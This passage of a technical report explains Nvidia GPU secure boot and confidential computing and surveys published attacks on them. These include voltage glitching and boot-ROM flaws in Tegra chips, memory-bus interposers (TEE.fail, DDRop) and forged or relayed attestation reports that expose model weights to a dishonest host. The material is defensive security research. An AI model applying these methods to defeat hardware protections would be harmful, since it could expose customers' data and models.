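3. The FSP checks the FMC and starts it.
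4. The FMC checks GSP-RM and starts it.

Fewer stages leave fewer places where a mistake could let unsigned code in. Researchers can also observe less from the host, since most of the process now happens inside the GPU. For example, the Linux kernel documentation doesn't explain how the FSP confirms that the key sent in the same message as a signature is Nvidia's. Without that confirmation, checking the signature proves nothing. The chip could compare the key with a stored hash of the genuine one, which is a common solution.

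Public accounts also disagree about SEC2's role in the newer chips. According to the kernel documentation, SEC2 plays no part in starting GSP-RM on Hopper and Blackwell. But Gu and colleagues, who studied the security processors in confidential mode, found signs in Nvidia's driver that SEC2 can start the GSP on Blackwell. Both may be right if Blackwell supports two methods, or if Nvidia changed the design between products.

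The FSP also controls settings that the owner can change without installing new firmware, including whether error correction and confidential computing are on. A chatbot company that rents a GPU therefore needs to know both these settings and which firmware is running.

### Where the knowledge came from

Much of this knowledge began with volunteers who wanted Nvidia cards to work on Linux. Developers of the open-source driver Nouveau partly reverse-engineered Nvidia's own driver, which was closed. The related envytools project produced a disassembler that turns compiled firmware for Nvidia's Falcon processor into readable instructions, and it documented the processor's registers and successive versions. The project never finished this work, and for several versions the description of the new features is only a note to figure them out. Mesa's *External Hardware Documentation and Resources*,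 a guide for developers of open-source graphics drivers, recommends envytools only for Maxwell and earlier chips.

Universities joined in early but on a smaller scale. In *Development Environment for GPU Control Firmware* (Fujii, Azumi and colleagues, 2012), a Japanese team built a compiler and debugging tools for the firmware on Nvidia's GPUs. The firmware they wrote with these tools added 2.3% to the execution time they measured. *Exploring Microcontrollers in GPUs* (Fujii, Azumi and colleagues, 2013) then described how such firmware could help manage a GPU's resources, and neither project was an attack.

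Zhu and colleagues later built their own firmware using the compiler support from envytools and the open-source firmware from nouveau. They wrote that any documentation on these processors usually came from unofficial sources. They also used envytools to refute PixelVault, an academic proposal to keep encryption keys in a GPU's registers, safe even from an attacker who controls the host. PixelVault's designers had assumed that nobody could replace a GPU program's code while it ran from the cache. But Zhu and colleagues found registers that empty the cache, with one function that they believed nobody had reported before.

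A software update from Nvidia broke another of PixelVault's assumptions. PixelVault relied on debuggers being unable to attach to a running GPU program unless the programmer had prepared for it. The next major version of CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform, removed that restriction. PixelVault's designers had mistaken a missing software feature for a property of the hardware, an easy mistake when the vendor doesn't document which limits come from hardware and which from software.

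People trying to run their own software on the Nintendo Switch made the next big contribution. The console's Nvidia Tegra X1 chip combines a CPU, a GPU and several Falcons. hexkyz and SciresM started with the disassembler and notes from envytools, spent years studying the Falcon that handles the console's keys, and published their findings on a community wiki. Their work explains how a Falcon enters Heavy Secure mode in more detail than envytools does, but it covers only one version of the processor in one product.

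In May 2022 Nvidia published the source code of its Linux kernel driver for Turing and later GPUs. Nvidia said its gradual move to a driver built around the GSP had made this possible. CUDA and the GSP's firmware, GSP-RM, remained closed, according to Spiria's *Nvidia frees its Linux drivers* (2022). Outsiders could now read how the driver starts GSP-RM and which requests it sends, but not how GSP-RM carries them out. Nouveau also benefited because it could use the same firmware as Nvidia's driver.

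The best public description of the boot process comes from Nova, a newer open-source Linux driver to which Nvidia's engineers contribute. When Fernandes (2025), who works at Nvidia, submitted the document on Falcon, he stated that all of it came from public sources, including Nvidia's open driver and nouveau's code. The Linux kernel documentation's *FWSEC (Firmware Security)* has a similar note. Nvidia's engineers presumably would have corrected any serious mistakes they noticed, but the documents don't disclose anything previously secret, and they include a warning that the details may change.

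Driver developers and hobbyists did most of the groundwork on Falcon, and Nvidia supplied much of what outsiders know about recent chips. Universities contributed mainly by stating what an attacker needs, testing particular security claims and publishing results that others could check.

### Glitching the Tegra X2

Secure boot works only if the processor carries out its checks correctly. In voltage glitching, an attacker briefly disturbs the chip's power supply, which can make the processor skip an instruction or calculate a wrong value. This can defeat the checks without breaking the cryptography. Smart-card makers have defended against such attacks since around 2000, and hackers have used similar methods on games consoles.

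In *The Forgotten Threat of Voltage Glitching* (2021), Bittner, Krachenfels and colleagues tested the Tegra X2, a 2016 chip that Tesla used in Autopilot and Mercedes-Benz used in its infotainment system. The team was based mainly at the Technical University of Berlin, but one author was an independent researcher who had earlier glitched the Tegra X1. The team assumed an attacker with physical possession of the device, and used cheap, readily available equipment on a development kit.

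The chip's boot ROM contains a hidden loader that Nvidia uses for testing. The loader accepts unsigned code, so Nvidia disables it in finished products by permanently setting tiny elements in the chip called fuses. At start-up, the processor checks the fuses to determine whether to run the loader. The researchers disrupted this check, and the processor ran the loader even though the fuses were still set to disable it. Their first success took about eight hours of automated attempts. Once they knew what worked, they could repeat it in under ten seconds, usually under two.

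The researchers could then run their own code with the highest privileges, before any signature check. They read out the whole boot ROM and several keys, and used them to decrypt the next stage of Nvidia's boot software. A glitch's effect lasts only until the chip restarts, but they argued that a small implant could repeat the glitch at every start, as commercial implants for the Nintendo Switch already did.

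The attack took more work than the eight hours suggest, because the researchers first had to find the hidden loader and understand the check that protected it. They could read part of the boot ROM without using a glitch. They also consulted leaked source code for the boot ROMs of the Tegra X1 and its updated version, which they said helped them enormously. Someone without the leak would probably have needed longer. But secrecy about the design was not enough to protect the chip, because a leak from one generation helped attackers understand the next.

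Nvidia reproduced the experiment, confirmed that the X2 and earlier chips were vulnerable, and said all newer Tegra chips had countermeasures. For existing products, it suggested covering sensitive parts of the circuit board with resin or metal shielding. The researchers thought a determined attacker could get around this by moving the chip to another board. New chips can monitor their own voltage, and their boot code can repeat important checks so that a single fault can't bypass them. The researchers recommended doing both, because neither stops every glitch.

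Nvidia has also added protections to its data-centre GPUs. It says that the Turing and Ampere generations added encrypted firmware, countermeasures against fault injection, and firmware revocation, which lets a chip reject an old version that has a valid signature but a known flaw. Hopper added an on-chip root of trust, the component that all later checks rely on. Turing and Ampere came out before the Berlin study, so Nvidia did not add their protections in response to it. The company's account does not describe how the fault countermeasures work or how Nvidia tested them, and the Berlin team did not attack a data-centre GPU. Encrypting firmware makes flaws harder to find for both attackers and university researchers.

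In *FACEB13D exploit* (September 2026), Krohn reported removing the limits on a mining card built on the A100's silicon, which shows that vendor locks on such chips can fail.

### Flaws in read-only boot code

Nothing checks the first stage of secure boot, so chip designers put it in read-only memory, where an attacker who controls the rest of the machine can't change it. The vendor can't change it either. According to MITRE's *TID-220*, an entry in a catalogue of threats to embedded devices, a flaw in this code stays in every affected chip, and owners may have to replace their devices.

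In 2018 a researcher named Temkin announced a flaw in the recovery mode of the Tegra X1's boot ROM that let anyone with physical access run unsigned code. According to The Register's *I got 99 secure devices but a Nintendo Switch ain't one* (2018), Nvidia could make small patches to the boot ROM in the factory but none after the chip had left. Nvidia and Nintendo could therefore protect only newly made Switch consoles. Updating the firmware that loads after the boot ROM would not help, because the attacker's code runs first. Revoking old firmware versions would not help either, because an attacker who controls the first stage can skip the check for revoked versions.

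A physical attack on one chip can also lead to a much easier attack on every chip of the same model. Elise Amber Katze, an independent researcher, began working on the Tegra X2 after Magic Leap shut down the servers needed to activate its Magic Leap One headset. In a December 2025 talk, *Making the Magic Leap past NVIDIA's secure bootchain*, Katze described using fault injection to copy the boot ROM from a development kit, then finding a flaw in its USB recovery mode. The flaw affects every Tegra X2 and can be exploited through the USB port without fault injection. Katze demonstrated it on Tesla's Autopilot hardware. Red Hot Cyber's *NVIDIA Tegra X2 Vulnerability* (2026) notes that Nvidia no longer makes the X2 and has fixed the most serious flaws in later chips, but X2s already in use will remain vulnerable.

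If someone found a similar flaw in the boot ROM of Hopper's FSP, Nvidia could fix it in new GPUs, but the owner of an existing one could keep exploiting it for as long as the chip worked. This would matter little to a company that owns its GPUs and wants them to be secure, but far more to a customer or treaty inspector who has to trust a GPU that someone else controls.

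## How Nvidia's confidential computing works, as reconstructed by outsiders

Nvidia designed GPU confidential computing (GPU-CC) to hide a customer's data from the machine's operator and to show a remote customer which firmware the GPU is running. Secure boot, which makes a GPU reject firmware that Nvidia has not signed, does neither. GPU-CC is meant to work even when the operator is the attacker, as long as nobody opens the chip's package.

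The chatbot company probably already encrypts its weights on disk and its users' prompts on the network, but a processor has to decrypt this data before using it. Confidential computing is supposed to protect data while a program is using it. MIG doesn't do this, because it separates customers from each other but not from the operator.

A trusted execution environment (TEE) on the CPU alone does not protect data that a GPU processes. Intel's and AMD's TEEs encrypt a virtual machine's memory with a key that the operator cannot obtain. Disks, network cards and GPUs can't read that memory, so the virtual machine has to encrypt whatever it sends them. A disk can store encrypted data as it is, but a GPU has to decrypt the data to compute with it. The GPU therefore needs the decryption keys, and the customer needs a reason to trust it with them.

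### How the researchers studied it

Most of what outsiders know about GPU-CC's internals comes from *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, a study of an H100 that Gu and colleagues at IBM Research and Ohio State University presented at the MLSys conference in 2026. A preprint of the study is titled *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (Gu, Stephen and colleagues, 2025).

Nvidia publishes the source code of two drivers that run inside the customer's virtual machine. The kernel-mode driver manages the GPU, and the Unified Virtual Memory (UVM) driver moves data between the CPU's memory and the GPU's. The researchers added logging to both and recorded the data each driver exchanged with the GPU. They also read the shared buffers from the host's side, as a dishonest operator would. Nvidia's CUDA libraries are closed-source, so the researchers replaced OpenSSL, an open-source encryption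 library that CUDA uses, with a version that recorded every call.

The researchers could not observe the processors inside the GPU this way, so they relied on Nvidia's patents, talks and forum answers, which leave large gaps. When a user asked on Nvidia's forum how two of the components work, in a thread titled *About CE and SEC2*, Nvidia replied that it does not document them further.

The researchers therefore observed the data crossing the PCIe link, but relied mostly on Nvidia's statements and on inference to describe the inside of the chip. For example, the driver creates keys for data going to the SEC2 processor but none for data coming back, which fits the researchers' account that SEC2 can decrypt data but not encrypt it.

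### The processors and protected memory

The Foundation Security Processor (FSP) begins secure boot as usual. GPU-CC then divides its work among three kinds of component:

- The GPU System Processor (GSP) negotiates encryption keys with the driver.
- SEC2 checks signed commands and erases memory. According to Nvidia's patents, it also sets up the protected part of the GPU's memory.
- The copy engines move data into and out of protected memory, decrypting it on the way in and encrypting it on the way out.

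Some servers have another security chip on the circuit board. An Nvidia engineer explained in a forum thread, *Are the On-Die Root of Trust and SEC2 security microcontroller physically the same thing?*, that this chip checks the FSP's firmware before the FSP's boot ROM checks it again. The FSP, GSP and SEC2 then start in that order.

The operator turns GPU-CC on or off, and the change takes effect only when the GPU resets. During this reset, the GPU blocks access to its memory until it has erased the previous customer's data, according to *Confidential Compute on NVIDIA Hopper H100* (Nertney, 2023).

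The GPU then reserves most of its memory, for example 90%, as a compute protected region that the host cannot read directly. Once a processing unit has used protected memory, the GPU stops it from accessing unprotected memory, so a program cannot simply copy its secrets out.

### Session keys

The driver and the GSP have to agree on a secret key even though the operator can read every message between them. They use a Diffie-Hellman exchange, which relies on the fact that

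(gᵃ)ᵇ = (gᵇ)ᵃ (mod p)

where "mod p" means the remainder after dividing by p. Suppose both sides publicly agree on g = 5 and p = 23. The driver secretly chooses a = 6 and sends the remainder of 5⁶, which is 8. The GSP secretly chooses b = 15 and sends the remainder of 5¹⁵, which is 19. The driver then calculates 19⁶ and the GSP calculates 8¹⁵, and both get a remainder of 2, their shared secret. An eavesdropper who saw only 5, 23, 8 and 19 would have to work out 6 or 15. This is easy here but infeasible with the very large numbers that real systems use.

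The exchange doesn't prove who is at the other end. An operator could agree on one secret with the driver and another with the GPU, then read everything while passing messages between them. The customer therefore also needs attestation, which proves the GPU's identity.

The driver and the GPU derive 44 keys from the shared secret. Six protect traffic with the GSP and six protect traffic with SEC2. The other 32 belong to eight copy engines, which use separate keys for each direction and for ordinary programs and drivers. Someone who obtained one key could read only part of the traffic.

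The encryption method, AES-GCM, also adds a tag to each message so that the receiver can detect any change. Each message uses a new 96-bit number called an initialisation vector, and both ends keep count. If an attacker records a message and sends it again, the GPU rejects the message because the count no longer matches.

Nvidia (2025) warns in its release notes that transfers fail when the numbers run out. A 96-bit counter would last for trillions of years at a billion messages a second, so the part that changes is probably much shorter. Replacing the keys regularly avoids this. As of August 2025, Nvidia did not support replacing them during operation on Blackwell or in Hopper's eight-GPU mode, where customers had to restart the virtual machine to get new keys.

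### How a prompt reaches the GPU

The GPU cannot read the virtual machine's private memory, so data has to pass through ordinary host memory that both can reach. Gu and colleagues call this a staging buffer, and Nertney and Mandakolathur call it a bounce buffer. A prompt takes the following route:

1. Software in the virtual machine encrypts the prompt and puts it in the staging buffer.
2. A copy engine fetches the encrypted prompt, checks its tag and decrypts it into protected GPU memory.
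3. The GPU processes the prompt without further encryption.
4. A copy engine encrypts the answer and puts it in the staging buffer, and software in the virtual machine decrypts it.

The operator can read the staging buffer at any time but should find only encrypted text there.

### The firewall on registers

The host normally controls a GPU through registers, small storage locations that hold settings and status information. A dishonest operator could misuse many of them, so GPU-CC blocks the host's access to most of them. Nvidia doesn't publish a full list of the registers or explain which ones remain accessible.

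Gu and colleagues tested the firewall by reading the whole 16 MB register space of an H100, four bytes at a time, with GPU-CC off and with it on. Each pass took about 4.19 million reads. With GPU-CC off, 7.94% of the reads, or about 333,000, returned a nonzero value, and 80.25% returned an error. With GPU-CC on, 1,042 reads returned a nonzero value, 0.19% returned an error, and 99.78% returned zero.

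The firewall hides most registers, but the researchers could not tell what most of the 1,042 visible values mean. They asked Nvidia to explain why the host needs them. The scan only read registers, so it does not show which ones the host can change.

### Attestation

Secure boot can still load flawed firmware, and the operator can switch GPU-CC off. The customer therefore asks the GPU for an attestation report before sending any secrets.

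The proof begins with the GPU's built-in identity key. Nertney reports that Nvidia destroys all other copies of the private key during manufacture. The GPU signs reports with a separate attestation key, which it derives at each full reset from a secret built into the chip and measurements of its firmware. Each measurement is a hash, so a different version of that firmware produces a different attestation key.

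Five certificates link the attestation key to Nvidia. The identity key signs the attestation key's certificate, and Nvidia's provisioning authority signs the identity key's certificate. Two more certificates connect the provisioning authority to Nvidia's root certificate, which the customer has to trust from the start.

A program called a verifier then carries out the checks:

1. It collects the certificates from the GPU and the driver. It replaces the root certificate with its own copy, in case someone has tampered with the driver.
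2. It checks each signature and asks an Nvidia service whether the company has revoked any of the certificates.
3. It requests a report containing a fresh random number of at least 128 bits, so that nobody can pass off an old report as new.
4. It checks the report's signature with the attestation key's certificate.
5. It downloads Nvidia's reference measurements for the driver and firmware versions named in the report, and checks the signatures on them.
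6. It compares the measurements in the report, which has 64 records, with the reference values.

If everything matches, the customer can mark the GPU as ready for work. The chatbot company could keep its model encrypted until then and release the decryption key only to a virtual machine that had passed the checks. But the customer is responsible for running the checks. According to Nvidia's release notes, users can set the ready signal themselves, so a careless customer could skip attestation and still run programs.

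A successful check shows that a genuine Nvidia GPU is running firmware that Nvidia approved, provided nobody has forged the report or taken it from another machine. The firmware could still have flaws. The customer also depends on Nvidia for the certificates, revocation service and reference values. Nertney describes an option to verify reports locally, without an internet connection, but warns that the local information about revoked certificates may be out of date.

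### Six data paths

Gu and colleagues identified six paths that data takes between the virtual machine and the GPU, and graded each for confidentiality and integrity. In the table, "possible weakness" means a weakness they considered low-risk.

| Data path | Confidentiality | Integrity | What the host can observe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commands between the driver and the GSP | Confirmed leak | Possible weakness | Message headers and positions in the queue |
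| Memory transfers through the GSP | Possible weakness | No problem found | Delays that depend on the transfer's size |
| Reports of memory faults | Possible weakness | No problem found | A pointer that moves with each new fault |
| Unified Virtual Memory | Confirmed leak | Possible weakness | The queue and completion signals for SEC2 |
| Memory erasure | Confirmed leak | Possible weakness | Erase commands and completion signals |
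| CUDA programs | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown, because the software is closed |

To study the commands, the researchers matched their log with 1,588 command types from Nvidia's software development kit. They could read the commands because they controlled the driver, but an operator could not, because the contents are encrypted when they cross the link. The headers and queue positions remain in plaintext, however, and the host can find them in memory. The length of a long message can also reveal what kind of command it is.

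The operator can also change the queue positions, which might make the GPU skip, repeat or reorder commands. The researchers describe no experiment in which this worked. The message counters should make the GPU reject repeated commands and may also help it detect missing or reordered ones.

The researchers timed all 4,394 memory transfers that took place while a virtual machine started, ran and shut down. Transfers of 4,096 bytes took noticeably longer than those of 8 to 256 bytes, but differences among the small ones were hard to see. An operator could therefore tell large transfers from small ones, but the timing reveals little about their contents.

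The researchers deliberately caused memory faults and found that the GPU encrypts its reports of them. The host can see only when a new report arrives, and faults are rare in normal use.

The UVM driver uses SEC2 to set up 16 pairs of secure channels for later use. The setup commands are in plaintext, but they are signed and contain no secrets. An operator could try to direct SEC2 to other commands, but SEC2 should reject them because the operator can't sign them. The queues for the secure channels are in protected memory.

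Commands to erase memory are also signed but not encrypted. SEC2 cannot encrypt its completion signal, so it sends the signal unprotected. An operator might be able to forge this signal so that the driver treats memory as erased when it hasn't been. The researchers did not demonstrate this, and the GPU separately erases its memory before moving to another customer.

### What the operator learns

These leaks expose the GPU's activity, not the chatbot's weights, prompts or answers. The researchers conclude that GPU-CC "secures bulk data, but not always the context around it". But weights and prompts mostly travel by the CUDA path, which the researchers graded as unknown because they saw CUDA collect the right encryption keys but could not follow everything it did with them.

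In a later performance study, *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, Asad and Grunseid (2026) copied 8.25 GiB from a B200 GPU to the CPU and recorded calls to OpenSSL's decryption function. They counted 17,505 calls, which processed 8.44 GiB. This is strong evidence that software had to decrypt the bulk data after it crossed the link, at least in that direction. It does not show whether CUDA also protects every command and argument.

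An operator might still learn something about the chatbot from timing. The timing of function launches was enough to identify language models across MIG partitions. Asad and Grunseid believe that each launch under GPU-CC passes through the GSP's command channel, where the operator could see the queue move. But Gu and colleagues found that the kernel-mode driver, which runs that channel, is barely involved in launches. The two teams used different GPUs, and neither tried to identify a model this way.

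An operator could probably also estimate the length of an answer. Software that serves language models often copies a result from the GPU back to the CPU after each new token, and encryption hides the token but not the transfer itself.

### Which processor does what

Nvidia's accounts differ on which processor produces the attestation report. The patents describe SEC2 doing this, a presentation suggests the FSP does, and the engineer in the forum thread said that part of the GSP's software signs the report. The patents and the presentation also differ on whether SEC2 or the FSP switches the GPU into confidential mode.

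Gu and colleagues argue that this doesn't matter to users, because users must trust all these processors anyway. Their argument is reasonable for a customer deciding whether to use GPU-CC, but the issue matters more to someone investigating a flaw in one processor, who needs to know whether that processor can reach the identity key.

### Hopper and Blackwell

A large model may need several GPUs, which exchange data over NVLink. In 2023 Nertney listed spying on NVLink among the attacks that the H100's encryption would prevent. But when Nvidia released a mode for eight Hopper GPUs, it left out NVLink encryption to improve performance. The passage in the 2025 white paper that corresponds to Nertney's list no longer mentions NVLink. The eight-GPU mode gives one virtual machine all the GPUs and the four switches between them, and attestation covers the switches too. No other customer can use the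 links, but the hardware's owner could read or change the data by attaching instruments to them.

Blackwell has dedicated hardware to encrypt NVLink traffic. The white paper described this encryption as available in August 2025, but Nvidia's release notes from the same month allowed only one Blackwell GPU per confidential virtual machine. A forum user later confirmed in *How does Blackwell support high performace NVLink encryption?* that eight B200s worked with encrypted links and a newer driver. Nvidia's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won't Slow You Down* now lists the feature for the B200 and B300.

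| Protection | Hopper H100 and H200 | Blackwell B200 |
|---|---|---|
| Data between CPU and GPU | Encrypted, through staging buffers | Encrypted, through staging buffers; direct encrypted access planned |
| Data between GPUs | Not encrypted in the eight-GPU mode | Encrypted |

Nvidia also designed Blackwell to work without staging buffers. With a compatible CPU, the GPU could read and write the virtual machine's private memory directly, and hardware would encrypt everything on the PCIe link. This should remove many of the leaks that Gu and colleagues found, because software would no longer have to decide how to protect each kind of message. Linux gained initial support for this design in February 2026, but Asad and Grunseid's B200s were still using staging buffers in June.

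Gu and colleagues did not test Hopper's eight-GPU mode or Blackwell, so their results don't show how well either protects NVLink. Asad and Grunseid measured only performance. They found that well-configured chatbots ran 1% to 3% slower with GPU-CC on, while standard software without the right settings ran 30% to 40% slower. Training on eight GPUs was 10% to 13% slower because the GPUs had to encrypt the large amount of data they sent each other. Nvidia advertises up to 98% of normal performance, but its own tests on the B300 found losses of 1% to 7.5%, depending on the workload.

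### Is the GPU's memory encrypted?

Gu and colleagues explain that on Hopper, the firewall blocks access to the high-bandwidth memory (HBM) inside the package, but the GPU does not encrypt what it stores there. Asad and Grunseid write that data stays encrypted in GPU memory, but they took the security of GPU-CC as given, so their statement is weak evidence.

Nvidia's white paper is unclear about whether the GPU encrypts its memory or only the data moving to and from it. It describes encryption on the paths into and out of the GPU, and then mentions keys "used to encrypt and decrypt the virtual machine and GPU memories". The 2023 white paper on the H100 has nearly the same wording. If Gu and colleagues are right about the H100, the sentence must refer to data in transit.

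According to the release notes, the RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell Server Edition encrypts traffic between the GPU and its external memory. That card's memory chips sit outside the processor's package, where an attacker could more easily reach the wiring. The notes contain no such statement about the B200 or Hopper GPUs, whose memory is inside the package.

Nvidia's design for Hopper depends on the package staying closed. An owner who managed to open it and probe the connections to HBM while the GPU was running could read a model's weights without breaking any encryption.

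## Attacks on attestation by someone who holds the machine

The owner of a server can defeat GPU-CC without opening the GPU's package. In October 2025, university researchers showed that they could pass Nvidia's attestation checks while their programs ran with no protection. They attacked the CPU's memory and exploited a gap in what a GPU's attestation report proves, without extracting any key from a GPU.

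### What a valid report proves

As *EnclaveX* (2026) explains, the signature and certificates for a valid report show that the GPU is a genuine Nvidia chip, and the firmware measurements show that it is running firmware Nvidia approved. The chatbot company may also conclude that this GPU is now processing its prompts, but neither check shows where the prompts are going.

Suppose the company rents server A from a dishonest owner, who has left confidential computing off. The company sends a fresh random number and asks for a report containing it. The owner forwards the number to server B, which has a genuine GPU in confidential mode, and passes B's report back as if it came from A. The signature is valid, the firmware is correct and the random number matches, so the company sends its weights to A. The random number proves only that some genuine GPU signed the report after the company asked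 for it.

The confidential virtual machine is supposed to prevent an attacker from presenting another GPU's report. Its driver requests the report from the GPU that it shares encryption keys with, and a separate report from the CPU shows that nobody has tampered with the virtual machine. Intel (2026) states in its documentation that the GPU's trust model relies on the CPU's TEE and that attesting the GPU alone is not a complete solution. An attacker who can forge the CPU's report can therefore pass off any GPU's report as their own.

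### Why encrypted memory leaks

The encryption that Intel's and AMD's TEEs use for main memory is deterministic, which means that the result depends only on the key, the memory address and the data:

ciphertext = E(key, address, data)

If a program writes the same value to the same address twice, anyone watching the wires sees the same ciphertext twice. Suppose a program writes a secret to one address one bit at a time, and the encryption turns 0 into 9C and 1 into 4E. An observer who sees 4E, 9C, 9C, 4E can tell that the secret is either 1001 or 0110. If the observer also knows that the program first set the address to 0, and saw 9C at that moment, they can match each ciphertext to its bit and work out that the secret is 1001, without learning the encryption key.

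Real memory encryption works on larger blocks, so this attack is practical only when a block has few likely values. The attack would fail if the encryption also depended on a number that changed with every write. The same four bits might then appear as 4E, 17, B2 and 0D.

Intel once used this kind of encryption on personal computers, in Software Guard Extensions (SGX), a TEE for individual programs. According to *TEE.fail*, by Chuang, Seto and colleagues, Intel dropped it on servers to increase protected memory from 512 MB to 1 TB.

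### TEE.fail

Two other attacks, WireTap and Battering RAM, came shortly before TEE.fail, both on Intel servers with older DDR4 memory. WireTap used an interposer costing under $1,000 to extract an SGX signing key in less than 45 minutes, according to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, an essay by a developer of TEE networks. Battering RAM used an interposer to make several memory addresses lead to the same physical location, which also exposed secrets (Sakurai, *TEE Anchor*, 2026).

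Chuang and colleagues, from Georgia Tech, Purdue and the company Synkhronix, then attacked DDR5, the memory in current servers. Earlier work had put the cost of equipment for such an attack at about $170,000. Chuang's group built theirs for under $1,000 with secondhand parts, and say a hobbyist could do the same. The attacker also has to control the host's operating system, but TEEs are supposed to stay secure even then.

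The researchers mainly targeted the key that Intel's attestation system uses to authenticate an individual machine. Both SGX and Trust Domain Extensions (TDX), Intel's TEE for whole virtual machines, depend on this key. When the CPU signs something, it processes the key a few bits at a time and uses each group to select an entry from a small table. The researchers built a dictionary of the encrypted entries and matched the selected ones against it to recover the bits. They needed to observe only one signing operation to recover the key.

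The machine had all of Intel's security updates and the highest trust status. With its key, the researchers could sign a report describing any virtual machine, including an unprotected one. According to the essay, they forged a report with nonsensical measurements that still passed verification at the highest level.

The result on AMD's newest server processors was more limited. The researchers extracted signing keys from a program inside a confidential virtual machine but did not report extracting AMD's attestation key. Sakurai names Intel's TEEs as examples of designs that keep the attestation key in main memory, where an interposer can observe it.

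### Borrowing another computer's GPU

Chuang and colleagues used the stolen Intel key to attack dstack, Phala Network's software for running applications in TDX. They forged the CPU's report and presented an Nvidia report from a different computer. Two applications, a tool for hosting programming notebooks and an interface for a language model, then passed Nvidia's attestation while running without TEE protection.

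The GPU's report was genuine and correctly described the GPU that signed it. But it was not bound to a particular virtual machine, so the researchers could present it alongside a forged CPU report. A dishonest owner could deceive the chatbot company the same way and read its weights and every prompt.

The attack does not expose a GPU's identity key or let anyone install altered firmware. The owner still needs access to a genuine GPU in confidential mode, but that GPU does not have to do any of the customer's work. The sample results in Intel's documentation include a unique number for each GPU. A verifier that recorded these numbers might detect one GPU apparently serving many customers at once, but would not detect a single substitution.

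### Forging reports without stealing a key

*DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, September 2026) describes an interposer that stops selected writes from reaching memory, so the CPU later reads old data as if it were new. Its parts cost $159, and an attacker can install it in minutes. The old data still decrypts correctly, and server TEEs cannot check that memory holds the latest value, a property called freshness.

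The researchers, from KU Leuven, ETH Zurich, Durham University and Google, used this to gain control of TDX's page tables. They could then overwrite the measurement that records what software a virtual machine started with. They did not need to steal the signing key, because the genuine CPU signed the report containing the false measurement. A virtual machine with a backdoor therefore passed as a trusted one.

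According to The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026), TEE.fail's equipment had to slow the memory down, which an attentive customer might notice. DDRop runs at full speed, and once the interposer is in place, the attacker can do everything else in software.

XCA's *Mior* (2026) describes a software-only attack on SEV-SNP, AMD's TEE for virtual machines. A dishonest operator redirects some of the security processor's memory traffic to a device they control, and can then read protected memory or forge valid attestation reports. DDRop and Mior both attack CPUs, but a report forged with either should also undermine GPU attestation, which depends on the CPU's report.

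### Relaying a genuine report

An attacker who cannot forge a report may still be able to relay a genuine one. The chatbot company would normally connect to its virtual machine using TLS, the protocol that encrypts most web traffic. Attested TLS adds attestation to this connection, so the company knows its data is going to the machine that produced the report. In a relay attack, the company accepts a report from one machine while its encrypted connection ends at another.

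In *Intra-handshake (aka Early) Attestation Considered Harmful* (Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues, 2026), a team led by Muhammad Usama Sardar at TU Dresden examined seven ways of binding a report to a connection. Four put a single value in the report: a random number from the TLS connection, a random number chosen for the attestation, a value that TLS derives early in the connection, or the server's public key. The other three combine these values. The researchers found that none of the seven prevents relay attacks, and they argue that a binding needs a secret shared by the two ends of that connection.

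The server's public key offers protection because only the real server should have the matching private key. Sardar (2026) explains that this protection disappears if the private key leaks through a software flaw or if someone outside the TEE supplied it. A machine's owner may be able to cause a leak, as Chuang and colleagues did when they extracted signing keys from a virtual machine on an AMD processor.

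The study covers only TLS 1.3 connections in which the server alone proves its identity and sends its report during the handshake, the exchange that sets up the encryption. The researchers modelled these connections in ProVerif, a tool that searches a mathematical model of a protocol for attacks. They recommend sending the report after the handshake. For reports sent during the handshake, they propose binding the report to the handshake's encryption keys, but they doubt that any such method alone can bind a report to the keys that protect the application's data.

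SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) confuses relay attacks with diversion attacks. In a diversion attack, the attacker sends the client to a server other than the intended one. *Identity Crisis in Confidential Computing* (Sardar, Moustafa and Aura, 2026) analysed diversion attacks separately. The newer study started from a model in which diversion was already fixed, and relay attacks still worked.

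Several developers changed their software in 2026. *Beyond the Identity Crisis*, by Oina and Miladinovic, describes how Cocos AI, a confidential computing platform, began binding attestation reports to the TLS session. In August, Cocos AI disclosed two critical flaws in how its software checked these reports, one for Intel and one for AMD. Privasys moved its attestation to after the handshake in September. Sardar and colleagues' September draft still lists Edgeless Systems' Contrast and Meta's AI system as vulnerable.

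*Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines* (2026) proposes another approach, in which the client starts the handshake but sends no data until it has verified the evidence for that connection. This would help the chatbot company, which must not send its weights before it knows who will receive them. But binding the CPU's report to the right connection does not help if the owner can forge the report.

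### Are these attacks out of scope?

Intel and AMD do not dispute the TEE.fail results. Intel says in its security announcement, *TEE.fail* (2025), that physical attacks of this type remain out of scope. AMD says the same in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) and adds that it plans no mitigations.

This is a reasonable position for a well-guarded cloud data centre. The essay on TEE networks describes armed guards, biometric checks and constant surveillance at Google's sites. An outsider could hardly bring in an interposer and attach it to the right server, and the cloud company has little reason to attack its own customers. The main risk is a rogue technician with access to the server racks, who would need only a few minutes to install a device like DDRop.

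Excluding physical attacks is much harder to justify when customers use a TEE because they don't trust the machine's owner. In some blockchain networks, for example, anyone can contribute a server from any location if it passes attestation. *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses* (2025) reports that the chipmakers also promote TEEs for servers in remote locations, where physical access is a leading threat, without prominently stating that they exclude physical attacks.

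Nvidia's 2025 white paper is harder to reconcile with this exclusion. In it, Nvidia promises protection against interposers on the host's DDR memory and excludes only "sophisticated" physical attacks, a description that hardly fits an interposer a hobbyist can build for under $1,000. But Nvidia depends on Intel or AMD to protect the host's memory, and neither company promises to stop this attack.

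### Binding the GPU to the virtual machine

Some systems check the CPU's and GPU's reports together. Intel's attestation service collects evidence from both, has Nvidia check the GPU's evidence and returns one combined result. *Decentralized Compute on Untrusted Hardware Using Intel TDX and Encrypted CVMs* (2026) describes a way to link the reports more tightly by including Nvidia's report in the data that the CPU signs. An attacker would then have to forge the CPU's signature to replace the GPU's report.

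This does not stop the TEE.fail attack, because the attacker has the key that signs the combined report. They can put another computer's GPU report inside a forged CPU report, and the signature will be valid.

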